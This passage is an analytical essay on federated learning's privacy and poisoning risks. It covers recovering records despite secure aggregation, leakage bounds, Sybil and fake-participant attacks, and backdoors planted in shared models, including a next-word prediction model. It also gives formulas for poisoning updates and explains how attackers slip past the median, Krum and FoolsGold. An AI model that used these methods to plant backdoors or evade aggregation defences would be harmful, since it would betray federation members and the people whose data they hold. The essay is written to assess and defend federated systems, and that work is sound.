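The attacker recovers a record by finding a neuron that only that record activated during the round. If the record consists of the numbers 2 and 5, training might change the neuron's two weights by 0.2 and 0.5 and its bias, a constant added to the weighted inputs, by 0.1. Dividing the weight changes by the bias change gives 2 and 5. If several records activated the neuron, the division gives a mixture of them, which the attacker can usually recognise because it does not look like real data. For example, a value of 0.37 would indicate a mixture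 if real records contain only zeros and ones.

The attacker then sorts the records by owner. All participants start a round with the same weights, and each participant's copy of a neuron stays unchanged until one of that participant's records activates it. So if only one of the records that changed a neuron would have activated it at the starting weights, all of those records must belong to the same participant. Each such finding links a few records, and the links from many neurons and rounds combine into larger groups.

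In simulations with five participants holding 100 records each, the attacker could watch training runs repeated with 20 different settings, as often happens when data scientists tune a model. The attack recovered 28 per cent of the records in a breast cancer dataset and 58 per cent in a set of small photographs, and its results improved with more rounds and more runs. The attack sorts records into groups without identifying their sources, but Owkin's *Defending against attacks on federated learning using secure aggregation* (2023) says that an attacker can make an educated guess. Someone who knows that one record belongs to a certain hospital can assign the rest of its group to the same hospital.

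MELLODDY's trunk had a fully connected layer and its fingerprints were easy to recognise, but its companies made only one training step per round, and sorting records by owner requires more than one. Pejó and colleagues suggest extra local steps as a defence against membership inference. Going from one step to several may weaken that attack but also make it possible to sort records by owner.

Marchand and colleagues propose that participants protect themselves by withholding changes to any neuron that too few of their own records activated. In their tests, withholding changes that came from four or fewer records cut recovery to almost zero with little or no loss of accuracy.

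### More participants against more rounds

Taking part in a larger sum should make each participant harder to pick out. Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, put an upper limit on this leakage. They measure it as mutual information, the amount by which seeing the sums reduces uncertainty about one participant's data. When each participant makes one training step per round, the leakage I satisfies

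I ≤ T × [C × d / ((N − 1) × B) + (d / 2) × log(N / (N − 1))]

for T rounds and N participants who each use B records at a time. C is a constant, and d is the number of independent directions in which the updates vary. Going from 10 participants to 100 makes both terms in the brackets ten or eleven times smaller. Ten times as many rounds would cancel nearly all of that gain.

Picking only K of the N participants per round leaves each participant's total leakage over T rounds about the same as when everyone takes part. Each participant then hides among K others instead of N, so the leakage each time it takes part is roughly proportional to 1/K. But it takes part only about T × K / N times, so its total leakage is roughly proportional to T / N, whatever the value of K. Participants who pass what they know to the server do not count towards N or K, because the server can subtract their updates.

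So and colleagues found that picking participants at random eventually exposes everyone. This seems to contradict Elkordy and colleagues' result, but the two teams make different assumptions about the other participants' updates. Elkordy and colleagues assume that all participants have similar data and that their updates vary randomly from round to round, so the other updates in each sum act as fresh noise that masks any one participant's. In So and colleagues' worst case, the updates never change, so the server can subtract them. Real training lies between these cases and probably moves towards the second as the model converges.

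In experiments on small images, Elkordy and colleagues estimated that a round with more than 20 participants leaked less than 5 per cent of the information in a participant's batch. That could still be harmful. They estimated that one colour image contains 1,403 bits, so a batch of 32 contains about 45,000, and 5 per cent of that is more than the information in one image. An attacker needs only one bit, a yes or no, for membership inference. The total leakage grew in proportion to the number of rounds, as the formula predicts.

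Their results also show that a training method that leaks less per round can leak more in total. Participants who made a single step per round leaked less in each round than those who worked through all their data, but they needed more rounds to reach the same accuracy. When the model of handwritten digits reached 85 per cent accuracy, single-step training had leaked 0.11 per cent of each participant's information, compared with 0.058 per cent for ordinary federated averaging.

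### Does every extra round help the attacker?

*Beyond Weights and Gradients* (2026) states that repeated rounds strictly reduce privacy, because every message exposes a little more about the data. Another *SoK*, a 2026 survey of systems in which weak devices delegate their training, disagrees that leakage must rise with every round. Whether it does depends on which secret the attacker wants and whether the attacker can link what it sees in different rounds.

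Measurements in *ERIS* (2026) help reconcile these views. With 50 participants and ordinary federated averaging, a membership test became more accurate as training progressed, then lost part of that gain before the run ended at round 250. A later version of a model can therefore reveal less than an earlier one. But an attacker who saved the earlier version still has it, so a longer run never leaves that attacker with less information.

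Some attacks use the whole collection. *United We Defend* (2026) tests defences against seven of them. One, FTA, follows the model's error and confidence on a record from round to round, because these tend to change differently for records in the training data. Another, FedMIA, measures how each participant's model responds to the record and uses the other participants' models to estimate how the target participant's model would respond if that participant did not have the record. It combines the evidence from all rounds. FedMIA requires access to individual models, which secure aggregation would hide.

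### How privacy losses add up

Differential privacy can limit what an attacker learns from all the rounds together, whatever method it uses. Each round uses up some of the allowance. Under the simplest rule, T rounds that each have a privacy loss of ε add up to a total of Tε. A second rule, called advanced composition, takes account of the fact that the losses are unlikely all to reach their maximum in the same direction. It gives a total of

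ε × √(2T × ln(1/δ)) + T × ε × (e^ε − 1)

where δ is a small extra probability that the limit fails. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, the totals are:

| Rounds | Simple rule | Advanced composition |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 25.7 |

Both rules are valid, so an operator can use whichever total is lower. *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (2026) recommends advanced composition for long runs and notes that adding secure aggregation does not change how the losses add up. To keep the total fixed over a longer run, an operator must therefore add more noise in every round.

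The drug data did not tolerate much noise. Pejó and colleagues trained a model on 295,750 compounds in one place, adding noise to protect each compound. A small amount of noise slightly reduced overfitting but gave an ε of 184,365, which is no meaningful protection. Ten times as much noise lowered ε to 7.3 but made the model useless. Only hiding a company's participation is proven to stop the attack on a departing member, and that would take even more noise.

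Google's keyboard models worked with ε values in a similar range, partly because so many phones contribute. The noise needed to hide one participant depends on the largest change that participant can make, not on how many others there are. Averaging divides this noise by the number of participants in the round, which was ten in MELLODDY and 6,500 in the Gboard run. A small federation that trains for a long time therefore has the hardest task, because it must protect participants over many rounds and has few of them to average the noise over.

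### Can a watcher rebuild a record?

Gradient inversion, the most alarming passive attack, tries to reconstruct data that the attacker has never seen. The attacker starts with a random image, calculates the update it would produce and adjusts the image until that update matches the one they observed. Early demonstrations recovered recognisable photographs, but recent studies find this much harder under realistic conditions.

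Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of gradient inversion in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*. They judged the passive kind the most practical, because it requires no special access, but its results were poor. Larger batches, higher resolution and several local training steps made it less effective. It also works less well once the model is trained, because different images then produce more similar updates. This limits what a long run offers, because the server can best separate participants' updates by subtraction in the late rounds, when an update is hardest to turn back into an image.

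*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) tested a passive server under conditions that strongly favoured the attack. The server saw individual updates, each computed from a single image, and knew the correct labels. The attack still failed on three object-detection models trained in the normal way. Among five modern image classifiers in their standard form, only Swin-T yielded a reconstruction with recognisable structure, and adding a second image to the batch reduced that reconstruction almost to noise.

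The researchers tested one image per setting and did not let the attacker use a model trained on similar images, although such a model can make reconstruction considerably stronger. Some older or simplified models were vulnerable. The researchers warn that the small, low-resolution networks common in medical imaging resemble these, so a hospital cannot assume that the reassuring results apply to its own model.

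Attacks that solve for the data exactly can handle more records. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that passive versions have recovered batches of up to 200 records, provided that the number of records in the batch is smaller than the number of values in each record. A photograph has thousands of values, but a table of patients may have only thirty columns. The attacker also has trouble telling whether an attack on a table has worked, because a wrong combination of age, blood pressure and income can look plausible, whereas a garbled face is obvious.

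This uncertainty has already affected a Swedish pilot, described by Valadi and colleagues, in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. Sweden's privacy regulator concluded that the model's weights might allow one provider to reconstruct the other's patient data, and the project was not extended. The pilot used tabular data, a type of data Valadi and colleagues did not test. Diana and colleagues recover exact records from tabular data, but their attack requires a server that tampers with the model.

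## How do more participants change who may attack?

Even if every member of a federation means well, an intruder may take over one of them. Each new member gives intruders another target, but it also reduces the weight of every other member's updates. Growth therefore makes the presence of an attacker more likely but may reduce the harm that one attacker can do. Which effect is larger depends largely on what a newcomer has to do to join.

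### The chance of at least one compromise

Let p be the probability that an intruder takes control of a given participant within a year. The participant gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p. If compromises are independent, meaning that one makes another neither more nor less likely, these probabilities multiply, and all N participants get through T years with probability (1 − p)^(NT). The probability that an intruder takes control of at least one is therefore

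1 − (1 − p)^(NT)

With an illustrative p of 1 per cent, this gives:

| Participants | One year | Three years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 26% |
| 100 | 63% | 95% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Only the product of number and duration matters here, so ten participants over thirty years run the same risk as a hundred over three.

Data on hospitals can replace the invented 1 per cent. *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* (McGlave, Nikpay and colleagues, 2023) reports that ransomware, which locks an organisation's computers until it pays, hit 163 of 4,531 US general hospitals from 2016 to 2021. That is 3.6 per cent in six years, or about 0.6 per cent a year. At this rate, the chance of at least one attack in three years is 17 per cent for ten hospitals and 84 per cent for a hundred.

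Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 2025* (2025), a statistical study of security incidents, puts a typical healthcare organisation's chance of a significant incident much higher, at 9.1 per cent a year. At that rate, ten organisations would have a 94 per cent chance of at least one incident within three years. The study counts more kinds of incident, including accidental leaks and system failures. It also describes its figures as upper-bound estimates, because they cover only organisations already in a database of past incidents.

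An attacker on a federation needs control of the computer that trains the model, and neither figure measures that. A ransomware gang may lock a billing system without touching that computer, and an undetected intruder may not appear in any database. The right p also varies between members and over time. The attacked hospitals had average revenues of $361 million, against $222 million for the rest, so a federation of large hospitals probably needs a higher p. The Cyentia Institute estimates that a typical firm's yearly risk rose from 2.5 per cent in 2008 to 9.3 per cent in 2024, so a calculation covering many years should multiply together a separate value of 1 − p for each year.

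### When one flaw reaches everyone

The formula is valid only if compromises are independent, but members that use the same software or supplier can fall together. Suppose each of 100 participants still faces a risk of about 1 per cent a year, but some or all of it comes from a shared supplier whose failure would expose everyone:

| Source of each participant's risk | At least one compromised in a year | All 100 compromised in a year |
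|---|---|---|
| Separate causes only | 63% | practically zero |
| Half separate, half shared | 40% | 0.5% |
| Shared cause only | 1% | 1% |

Every row has an average of about one compromised participant. A shared supplier is the only thing here that could give an attacker the whole federation at once, yet it would look safer to an operator who read only the middle column. If the supplier adds a new risk instead of replacing an old one, both columns get worse.

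Hospitals have already failed together in this way. According to *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion*, the WannaCry ransomware put 50 British hospitals out of action in 2017, although nobody had aimed it at them. *Cyberbiosecurity in Advanced Manufacturing Models* attributes the damage largely to unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. An attack on a shared supplier can spread harm further. The 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims, exposed the data of 100 million people and disrupted care across the United States, according to *Ransomware Attacks and Data Breaches in US Health Care Systems* (Jiang, Ross and Bai, 2025). However, an attacker would need control of a hospital's own computers to send false updates, and the loss of a supplier's service does not provide that control.

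Suppliers are more dangerous when they have access to their customers' systems. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2021) examined the 50 largest incidents that involved several organisations. The most expensive usually spread through trusted access or shared data rather than through malicious partners. A federation adds another shared component, the program that every member runs to train the model. A flaw in that program could expose all the members, however different their other systems are.

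### Presence and influence

One hostile participant may be enough for spying, since the server usually sends it the model whenever it takes part. Sabotage also requires influence over the model. If the server averages m updates with equal weight, changing one update moves the average by 1/m of that change, which is a tenth with ten participants and a thousandth with a thousand.

This dilution protects the model only if the server limits what a participant can send. Without a limit, one participant in a thousand can multiply its false update by a thousand and regain all the lost influence. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) point out in *Fake or Compromised?* that a single participant can destroy a model this way. If the server weights updates by the number of records, a participant can also gain influence by claiming more records than it has.

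One remedy, norm bounding, sets a maximum length τ for updates. The length ‖u‖ of an update u is the square root of the sum of its squared changes. The server shrinks any update that is too long to

u × τ / ‖u‖

If all updates also have equal weight and a of the m participants are attackers, the attackers can together push the average by at most (a / m) × τ in a round. This limit depends on the fraction of participants who are attackers, so one attacker among ten can push the average as far as 100 among a thousand.

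Growth alone does not raise this share. If intruders stay for d years on average before someone removes them, they control about N × p × d participants at any moment, which is an expected share of p × d for every N. If p is 1 per cent and the average stay is three months, that share is 0.25 per cent. A federation of ten would usually have no hijacked members, while a federation of 1,000 would have two or three at a time, and their hijackers may have different goals.

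The 2023 survey *Security and Privacy Issues of Federated Learning* states that poisoning is likely when there are many participants and may be more effective in a larger system. The first claim holds because each added participant raises the chance that at least one is hostile, but the second follows only if the proportion of hostile participants also rises as the system grows.

In larger rounds, hostile participants are also less likely to form, by chance, at least half of those selected. If a fifth of all participants are hostile and the server picks at random, the probability of this is 3.3 per cent in a round of ten and less than one in a billion in a round of 100.

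Robust aggregation combines updates in a way that limits the influence of outliers. An important threshold is when half the participants are malicious. Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, tested several robust aggregation rules. They divided 546,028 hospital admissions among ten simulated hospitals, which trained a model to predict which patients would die in hospital. From the tenth round, fake participants joined and trained on real records with the outcomes reversed. The table gives the probability that the final model assigned a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing would score 0.5.

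| Defence | 5 fakes (33%) | 10 fakes (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (weighted average) | 0.741 | 0.250 |
| Median of each model weight | 0.883 | 0.186 |
| Krum, which keeps the update closest to its neighbours | 0.889 | 0.113 |
| FoolsGold, which distrusts participants that resemble one another | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Admission by credential | 0.872 | 0.873 |

The ten honest hospitals took part throughout. The median and Krum worked well when a third of the participants were fake, but when half were fake, the resulting model learned the reversed outcomes. FoolsGold still worked because the fakes shared an aim and so sent similar updates. In another test, five fakes each sent different random numbers. FoolsGold then flagged the honest hospitals as suspiciously similar, and the score fell to 0.464. Only admission by credential worked against every kind of fake participant, because it rejected them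 regardless of their updates.

### What admission has to establish

A small consortium can examine an applicant, check that it is a separate organisation and sign a contract with it. The contract deters cheating only if a court can enforce it. Contracts are therefore more reliable for ten hospitals under one regulator than for 500 hospitals in forty countries, where some hospitals may be beyond the others' legal reach.

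Vetting also becomes harder as applications multiply. A committee that visits each new member cannot visit thousands, so it will probably switch to an automatic check. Suppose the check accepts one bogus applicant in a hundred. Someone who applies a hundred times under different names then has a 63 per cent chance of getting in at least once.

Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, explains why such impostors are hard to exclude. He distinguishes an entity, such as a person or a company, from the identities it presents to others. Without a trusted authority, a system can only ask newcomers to do something that one entity could not do for several identities at once, such as solving a puzzle within a time limit. Douceur proves four limits on this approach:

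- The puzzle must be easy enough for the weakest honest newcomer. An attacker with 50 times that newcomer's computing power can pass as 50 newcomers.
- If newcomers take the test at different times, an attacker can reuse one computer for any number of identities.
- If existing members can vouch for new ones, an attacker with enough accepted identities can vouch for as many more as it likes.
- If honest members do not coordinate their tests, even a weak attacker can win over one group of them after another. With 100 honest members and five vouchers per newcomer, it can obtain 20 identities.

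Douceur concludes that large systems cannot prevent Sybil attacks without some central authority. If a system tolerates a share φ of hostile identities and each attacker can present g identities, it tolerates only a share φ / g of hostile entities. If each attacker used ten identities, a rule that withstands 30 per cent hostile updates would therefore fail once more than 3 per cent of the people behind the updates were hostile. Douceur also expects the number of faulty entities to grow with the system. That is plausible, but he does not measure it, and the number could grow without the share increasing.

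Federated learning usually has a central server, which could act as the identity authority if it checked who was connecting. In the scheme that Tertulino and colleagues tested, a licensing board or health ministry checks each hospital's documents and signs a digital credential, and the system discards updates from anyone without one. All 15,785 attempts by fake participants to submit updates during training failed. To get a credential for a fake participant, an attacker would have to deceive or corrupt the issuer. The scheme records admissions on a blockchain that every member can inspect, but the researchers acknowledge that ordinary digital certificates would exclude fakes just as well, with less overhead, if the members trust a single operator.

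A participant with valid credentials can still attack. When the largest of the ten hospitals reversed the outcomes in its own records, the average score under weighted averaging fell from 0.872 to 0.746. When the two largest did so, it fell to 0.411. Combining credentials with the median instead of weighted averaging kept the score at 0.893 or higher in both cases. Admission control kept the hostile share low enough for the median to limit the damage. The ten hospitals were subsets of one hospital system's records, and no test covered insiders who plan together or target particular patients.

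### The price of a fake participant

To make up a share f of a federation with N honest participants, an attacker needs

f × N / (1 − f)

identities. A tenth of a federation with ten honest hospitals takes two fakes, after rounding up. A tenth of a federation with a million honest phones takes 111,111. If an identity costs one cent, that is about €1,100, and if it costs €100, about €11 million. Size therefore protects a federation only where identities are expensive.

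Fake participants can do damage without any real data. *MPAF* (2022) introduced the first poisoning attack on federated learning that relies on them alone. The attacker picks a useless model with random weights, w_bad, and each fake participant sends

λ × (w_bad − w_now)

where w_now is the current model and λ is a large number. The updates pull the shared model towards the useless one. In an experiment on shopping records, 10 per cent fakes reduced accuracy by 32 per cent, even though the server discarded the highest and lowest values of each weight before averaging.

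Researchers disagree about which systems are vulnerable to fake participants. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) describes fake participants as practical because one laptop can imitate many phones with emulators, giving Google's next-word prediction as an example. Mozaffari and colleagues reply that attackers cannot add many fakes to systems such as Gboard and Apple's Siri, though they may succeed with applications built on third-party software. They point out that studies of well-protected systems usually assume that attackers hijack less than 1 per cent of real participants, while studies of fake participants assume more than 10 per cent. They also describe a mixed attack, in which an attacker hijacks a few real devices and uses their data to generate convincing data for many fakes.

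### What a check on the phone establishes

Google's published design supports Mozaffari's team on this point, because the server accepts only phones that pass Android's attestation check. In outline, the phone produces a signed statement about its own condition and the app's, and the server checks the signature. An emulator on a laptop should fail this check, so an attacker who wants a thousand identities must obtain a thousand genuine phones or defeat the attestation.

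Bonawitz and colleagues say that attestation gives "some protection" against poisoning through compromised devices. The phone farms mentioned earlier still pass attestation, which does not check what people type. If a farm's owner types a brand name on every phone, the genuine app will train on it like any other text.

Attestation also makes Google depend on the security of the phones' signing keys. Douceur warns that a system that relies on someone else's identity checks can lose its protection when an apparently unrelated change weakens those checks. In his example, a storage network identified computers by their internet addresses, and a proposal to let computers change their addresses for privacy could have weakened that check. For a keyboard federation, a leak of signing keys or a decision to accept older phones with weaker security could have a similar effect.

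Still, Google writes the software on every participating phone, can update it and decides which phones join a round. Twenty hospitals that maintain their own computers and prepare their own data may be under much looser control than tens of millions of phones. The table compares two real federations with two invented ones:

| Federation | Participants | What a newcomer must show | How one attacker could become many |
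|---|---|---|---|
| MELLODDY | 10 | A signed agreement | Set up convincing drug companies |
| Gboard | Tens of millions | A genuine phone and app | Buy or hijack real phones |
| Phone app without device checks (invented) | 1 million | A working copy of the app | Run emulators |
| Open research project (invented) | 20 | An email address | Open more email accounts |

The research project is among the smallest but is the easiest to flood, so an analyst cannot infer the likely attackers from the number of participants alone.

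### When the law stands in for an attacker model

Some designers assume that regulation will keep participants from breaking the protocol. In *FuSeFL*, Ghoflsaz Ghinani and Sadredini (2025) propose a system that hides both the data and the model from participants. They treat all participants as honest-but-curious because they expect formal agreements and privacy laws, such as HIPAA for American health data and GDPR for European personal data, to limit the risk of anyone breaking the protocol. The system is meant to handle tens of thousands of participants, and their examples are hospitals, financial institutions and mobile devices.

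The inference is reasonable for a dozen hospitals under contract. It doesn't extend to a phone owner, whom HIPAA does not regulate and who has probably signed nothing the other participants could enforce. In addition, both laws govern the handling of personal data, and a participant can poison a model without mishandling any personal data.

A hospital's legal duties do not restrain someone who breaks into it. Jiang and colleagues counted 6,468 large data breaches at organisations covered by HIPAA between late 2009 and October 2024. Hacking and other computer incidents made up 4 per cent of these breaches in 2010 and 81 per cent in 2024. If FuSeFL had 10,000 participants and all were hospitals, ransomware would hit about 60 of them a year at the rate above, even though all of them had these legal duties.

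Other recent designs for regulated organisations differ on this point. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) also relies on the legal and reputational consequences of cheating, but applies the argument to a few servers run by separate organisations. The argument is easier to defend for servers, because their number can stay at three however many participants join. But the paper also assumes that all participants are honest-but-curious, and their number can grow. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) considers malicious behaviour in the aggregation of updates but claims no protection against malicious participants. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) is designed for banks and hospitals, which are as regulated as the hospitals in FuSeFL, but it assumes that some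 members will send corrupted updates because of a fault, poisoned data or a hijacked computer.

An attacker with several identities could defeat FuSeFL's secrecy without breaking the protocol at all. In each round, the system arranges participants in pairs and splits the model into two random-looking shares, one for each partner. A single share reveals nothing, but the two add up to the model. Ghoflsaz Ghinani and Sadredini argue that partners cannot collude because they do not know who they are paired with. But an attacker who owns both identities in a pair already has both shares and can find the match by trying its shares together. If hidden ownership has no effect on the pairing, an attacker with a of the N identities gets on average

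a × (a − 1) / (2 × (N − 1))

pairs of its own per round. With two identities among 10,000, that is one pair in about 10,000 rounds. With a hundred, it is one pair every two rounds. FuSeFL tries to keep related participants apart by using information such as shared ownership, which helps only if someone has verified who owns what.

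## What can hostile participants do over many rounds?

An attacker that has joined a federation, or hijacked a member, still has to act through the training rounds. What it can achieve depends on how often the server selects it and how much of its effect on the model lasts between selections.

### False data and false updates

An attacker can falsify its records and then train on them as instructed, or it can falsify the update itself. *Secure-CHG* (2026) sorts poisoning attacks by these means and by whether the attacker wants to damage the model in general or only on chosen inputs. Each combination is possible:

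| | General degradation | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| False data | A hospital reverses its patients' outcomes | A police force labels crimes filmed in the dark as normal |
| False updates | Fake phones pull the model towards random weights | A hijacked phone alters weights that honest training rarely changes |

Code audits and phone checks do not detect false data, but false data can affect the model only through training, which limits the harm. In the earlier example of three hospitals, the first could lower the average weight from 3.5 to 0.5 by submitting an invented value. If it instead trained on false records and got 1.0, when honest training would have given 2.0, the average would fall only to 3.4.

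A drop in the model's overall performance shows up as soon as someone tests it. That may suit an attacker who wants the federation to abandon the model, but a backdoor is useful only while people keep using the model.

### How often an attacker gets a turn

If the server draws 10 of 100 participants at random in each round, the probability that it draws a given participant in five given consecutive rounds is 0.1^5, or 0.00001. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call an attack that depends on this almost impossible and criticise earlier studies for letting attackers choose the rounds in which they act.

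That figure applies to one participant acting alone. If a of the 100 collude, the probability that the server draws at least one of them in a round is

1 − C(100 − a, 10) / C(100, 10)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k participants from n. With five colluders this is 41.6 per cent. One colluder can continue what another began, so the group needs only one member present each time. That happens in five given consecutive rounds with probability 0.416^5, or about 1.25 per cent. A run of 1,000 rounds has 996 points at which a five-round stretch could start, so about twelve such stretches are to be expected. Some overlap, and together they form about seven separate streaks.

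| Attacker | Rounds with at least one hostile participant | Expected five-round stretches in 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 100 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 5 of 100 | 41.6% | 12 |
| 10 of 100 | 67.0% | 134 |
| A member of a cross-silo federation | 100% | 996 |

An attacker can be present in a round without controlling it. When ten of 100 participants are selected at random for each round, five colluders hold on average half a place. Chen and colleagues calculate that an attacker must control about 70 of the 100 participants to have a 99 per cent chance of holding at least four of the ten places in a round. Random selection therefore rules out attacks that need a large share of every round, but still allows those that need only a regular presence.

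Devices in phone systems take part much less often. Avent and colleagues give typical figures of 50 to 5,000 devices per round, drawn from a million or more, and expect each device to take part only once in a training task. The owner of a single phone cannot choose which round that is. A member of a cross-silo federation acts in every round, so it can wait for the best moment, repeat an attack that failed or renew a backdoor until training ends.

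### Does a backdoor outlast the attacker?

Between an attacker's turns, honest participants continue to train the model, and their updates can overwrite a backdoor. In *Neurotoxin*, Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) explain that a backdoor depends on the attacker's values for certain weights, and every honest update that changes those weights may spoil it. Most of the change in an honest update falls on a small number of weights, so their attack places the backdoor in the others.

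The test used a next-word prediction model and 8,000 simulated devices, ten of which took part in each round. After the attacker stopped, an ordinary backdoor worked less than half the time within 11 rounds and had disappeared after 24. The new backdoor still worked more than half the time for 67 rounds and left traces for over 170. The attacker had sent at least 40 false updates at regular intervals. If devices were selected at random, an attacker would need to control about 15 of the 8,000 to expect 40 turns in the task's 2,200 rounds, and those turns would come irregularly.

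Later attacks last longer. *SPA* (2025) makes the model's internal representations of inputs with the trigger resemble those of ordinary examples from the attacker's target class, so honest training on that class is less likely to remove the backdoor. In a test with no server defence, three hostile participants, selected at random, attacked during a window of 100 rounds. Their backdoor stayed above 90 per cent success for the remaining 900 or so rounds, while most of the older attacks faded quickly. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) still describes backdoor survival after the attacker leaves as underexplored.

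*STAIN-FL* (Kaur, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) simulated a small federation of four agencies that trained a model to recognise crimes in surveillance video. All four took part in each of 1,000 rounds. One agency, which held 38 per cent of the training videos, taught the model to treat crimes filmed in low light as normal. It poisoned the model either continuously or intermittently during an early phase, then stopped. The researchers used plain weighted averaging and FedProx, a variant that keeps each participant's model closer to the shared one.

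| Poisoning | Method | Loss of general accuracy during the attack | Peak share of low-light crimes missed | Later rounds in which the model missed at least 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermittent | Averaging | 1.66% | 56.7% | 336 |
| Continuous | Averaging | 7.51% | 77.1% | 301 |
| Intermittent | FedProx | 1.03% | 54.2% | 308 |
| Continuous | FedProx | 4.23% | 72.6% | 316 |

Accuracy in this federation fluctuated by 2 to 3 per cent without any attack, so the loss from intermittent poisoning would be hard to notice. Kaur and colleagues also conclude that a backdoor lasts longer after intermittent poisoning than after continuous poisoning, but the evidence for this is weaker. In one setting, the backdoor took 250 rounds to settle below 25 per cent after intermittent poisoning and 53 after continuous poisoning. The averages were 120 and 82 rounds, and with FedProx the backdoor lasted longer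 after continuous poisoning, at 136 rounds compared with 119. The last column also overstates the backdoor's effect, because it includes crimes that an unpoisoned model would have missed in the dark.

Expelling a hostile member does not immediately remove what it planted in the model. A federation that discovers an attacker late in a run may have to return to an earlier version of the model or train for many more rounds without the attacker.

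### How the median and Krum limit a false update

Of the 14 federated learning platforms that Chen and colleagues list, only three offer robust aggregation. Most rely on plain averaging.

The median rule sorts the participants' values for each weight and takes the middle one. Suppose three honest participants send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and two hostile ones both send −28. The average is −10.6, but the median is 0.9. If three of the five were hostile and sent −28, the median would be −28, so the rule needs an honest majority.

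If the server expects at most f hostile updates among n, Krum adds up each whole update's squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and keeps only the update with the smallest total. With five participants and one expected attacker, it considers two neighbours each. If the values are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and −28, it chooses 1.0, which has a total of 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. Its guarantee requires

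n > 2f + 2

so Krum tolerates slightly fewer attackers than the median:

| Participants in the round | Most hostile updates for the median | Most hostile updates for Krum |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 4 | 3 |
| 25 | 12 | 11 |
| 100 | 49 | 48 |

For a federation of four agencies like the one above, Krum's guarantee does not cover even one hostile member.

These limits also do not guarantee a good model. *Fall of Empires* (2019) tested both rules with 25 updates, including the largest number of hostile ones in the table. The hostile updates pointed in the opposite direction to the honest average, and the median failed. Krum withstood large false updates but failed against small ones, which lay close enough together to look like a reliable group. A backdoor may need far fewer attackers. In *DOPA* (2025), a single hostile participant's backdoor kept a success rate close to 100 per cent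 through 2,000 rounds under FoolsGold and a version of the median for whole updates. It remained effective for up to 1,200 rounds when the server discarded the highest and lowest values of each weight.

### Why honest differences help the attacker

In the median example, the hostile participants gained nothing by sending −28. If they had sent 0.9, the median would still have been 0.9, and their updates would have matched an honest one. The range of honest values limits how far they can move the median. If the honest participants had sent −1, 1 and 3, two attackers sending −1 could have moved the median from 1 to −1, a shift of 2 instead of 0.1.

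When participants have different data, their updates vary more, which makes a hostile update harder to detect. A children's hospital may need to change the model in ways that no general hospital does. A rule lenient enough to accept its update would also accept a hostile update of the same size, and a stricter rule would discard the hospital's update as an outlier.

Robust aggregation rules can do harm even when every participant is honest. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives an example in which an odd number of participants each send +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true mean is 0, but the median is always +1 or −1, however many participants there are. In the paper's experiment on handwritten digits, half the images showed one digit, a quarter showed another, and so on. With the median or Krum, the model learned only the two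 most common of the ten digits, although there were no attackers.

The median may therefore work less well among separate hospitals than in the previous section, where all ten belonged to one hospital system.

### Small pushes in one direction

An attacker that participates in many rounds can keep each update within the range of honest updates and let the effect build up, as long as its updates push in the same direction. Shifting a weight up by 0.01 every round changes it by 1 after 100 rounds, whereas shifting it up or down by 0.01 at random typically changes it by only about 0.1, because the shifts mostly cancel.

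Random noise is therefore a weak attack. *PoCQ* (2026) tested a defence with four hostile participants who added noise and sixteen honest ones. The defence removed the strongest noise completely, and the model reached 77.15 per cent accuracy. The defence missed nearly all of the weakest noise, but that noise did little harm, and the model still reached 74.65 per cent.

Many stronger attacks also undo some of their own work because their pushes on the model change direction from one round to the next. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* examined two such attacks on a model that recognises handwritten digits. Late in training, more than 35 per cent of the individual pushes in one attack, and more than 40 per cent in the other, changed direction between rounds. The paper's own attack, PoisonedFL, keeps the direction fixed throughout. In many experiments,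 it reduced the model to random guessing despite a defence.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that a defence without memory cannot prevent this kind of accumulation. Their result covers any rule that ignores which participant sent which update in earlier rounds, including the median and Krum. For some training problems, however long training lasts, the model's expected error exceeds the lowest possible error by at least

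c × δ × σ² / μ

Here δ is the hostile fraction, σ² measures the random variation in honest updates, μ describes how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from the best one, and c is a constant. The bound rises with σ² because hostile changes are easier to hide when honest updates vary more.

Their remedy is momentum, a running average of each participant's updates:

average_now = (1 − β) × update_now + β × average_before

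With momentum β = 0.9, random variation of size 1 from round to round shrinks to about 0.23, while a constant push of 0.5 remains 0.5. The push was half the size of the noise and is now more than twice its size, so a robust rule can limit it. Combined with such a rule, momentum provably defeats this attack when participants have similar data. If one hospital's patients differ permanently from those of the other hospitals, its honest updates will also point in a constant direction, and averaging over time will make them stand out just as an attacker's would.

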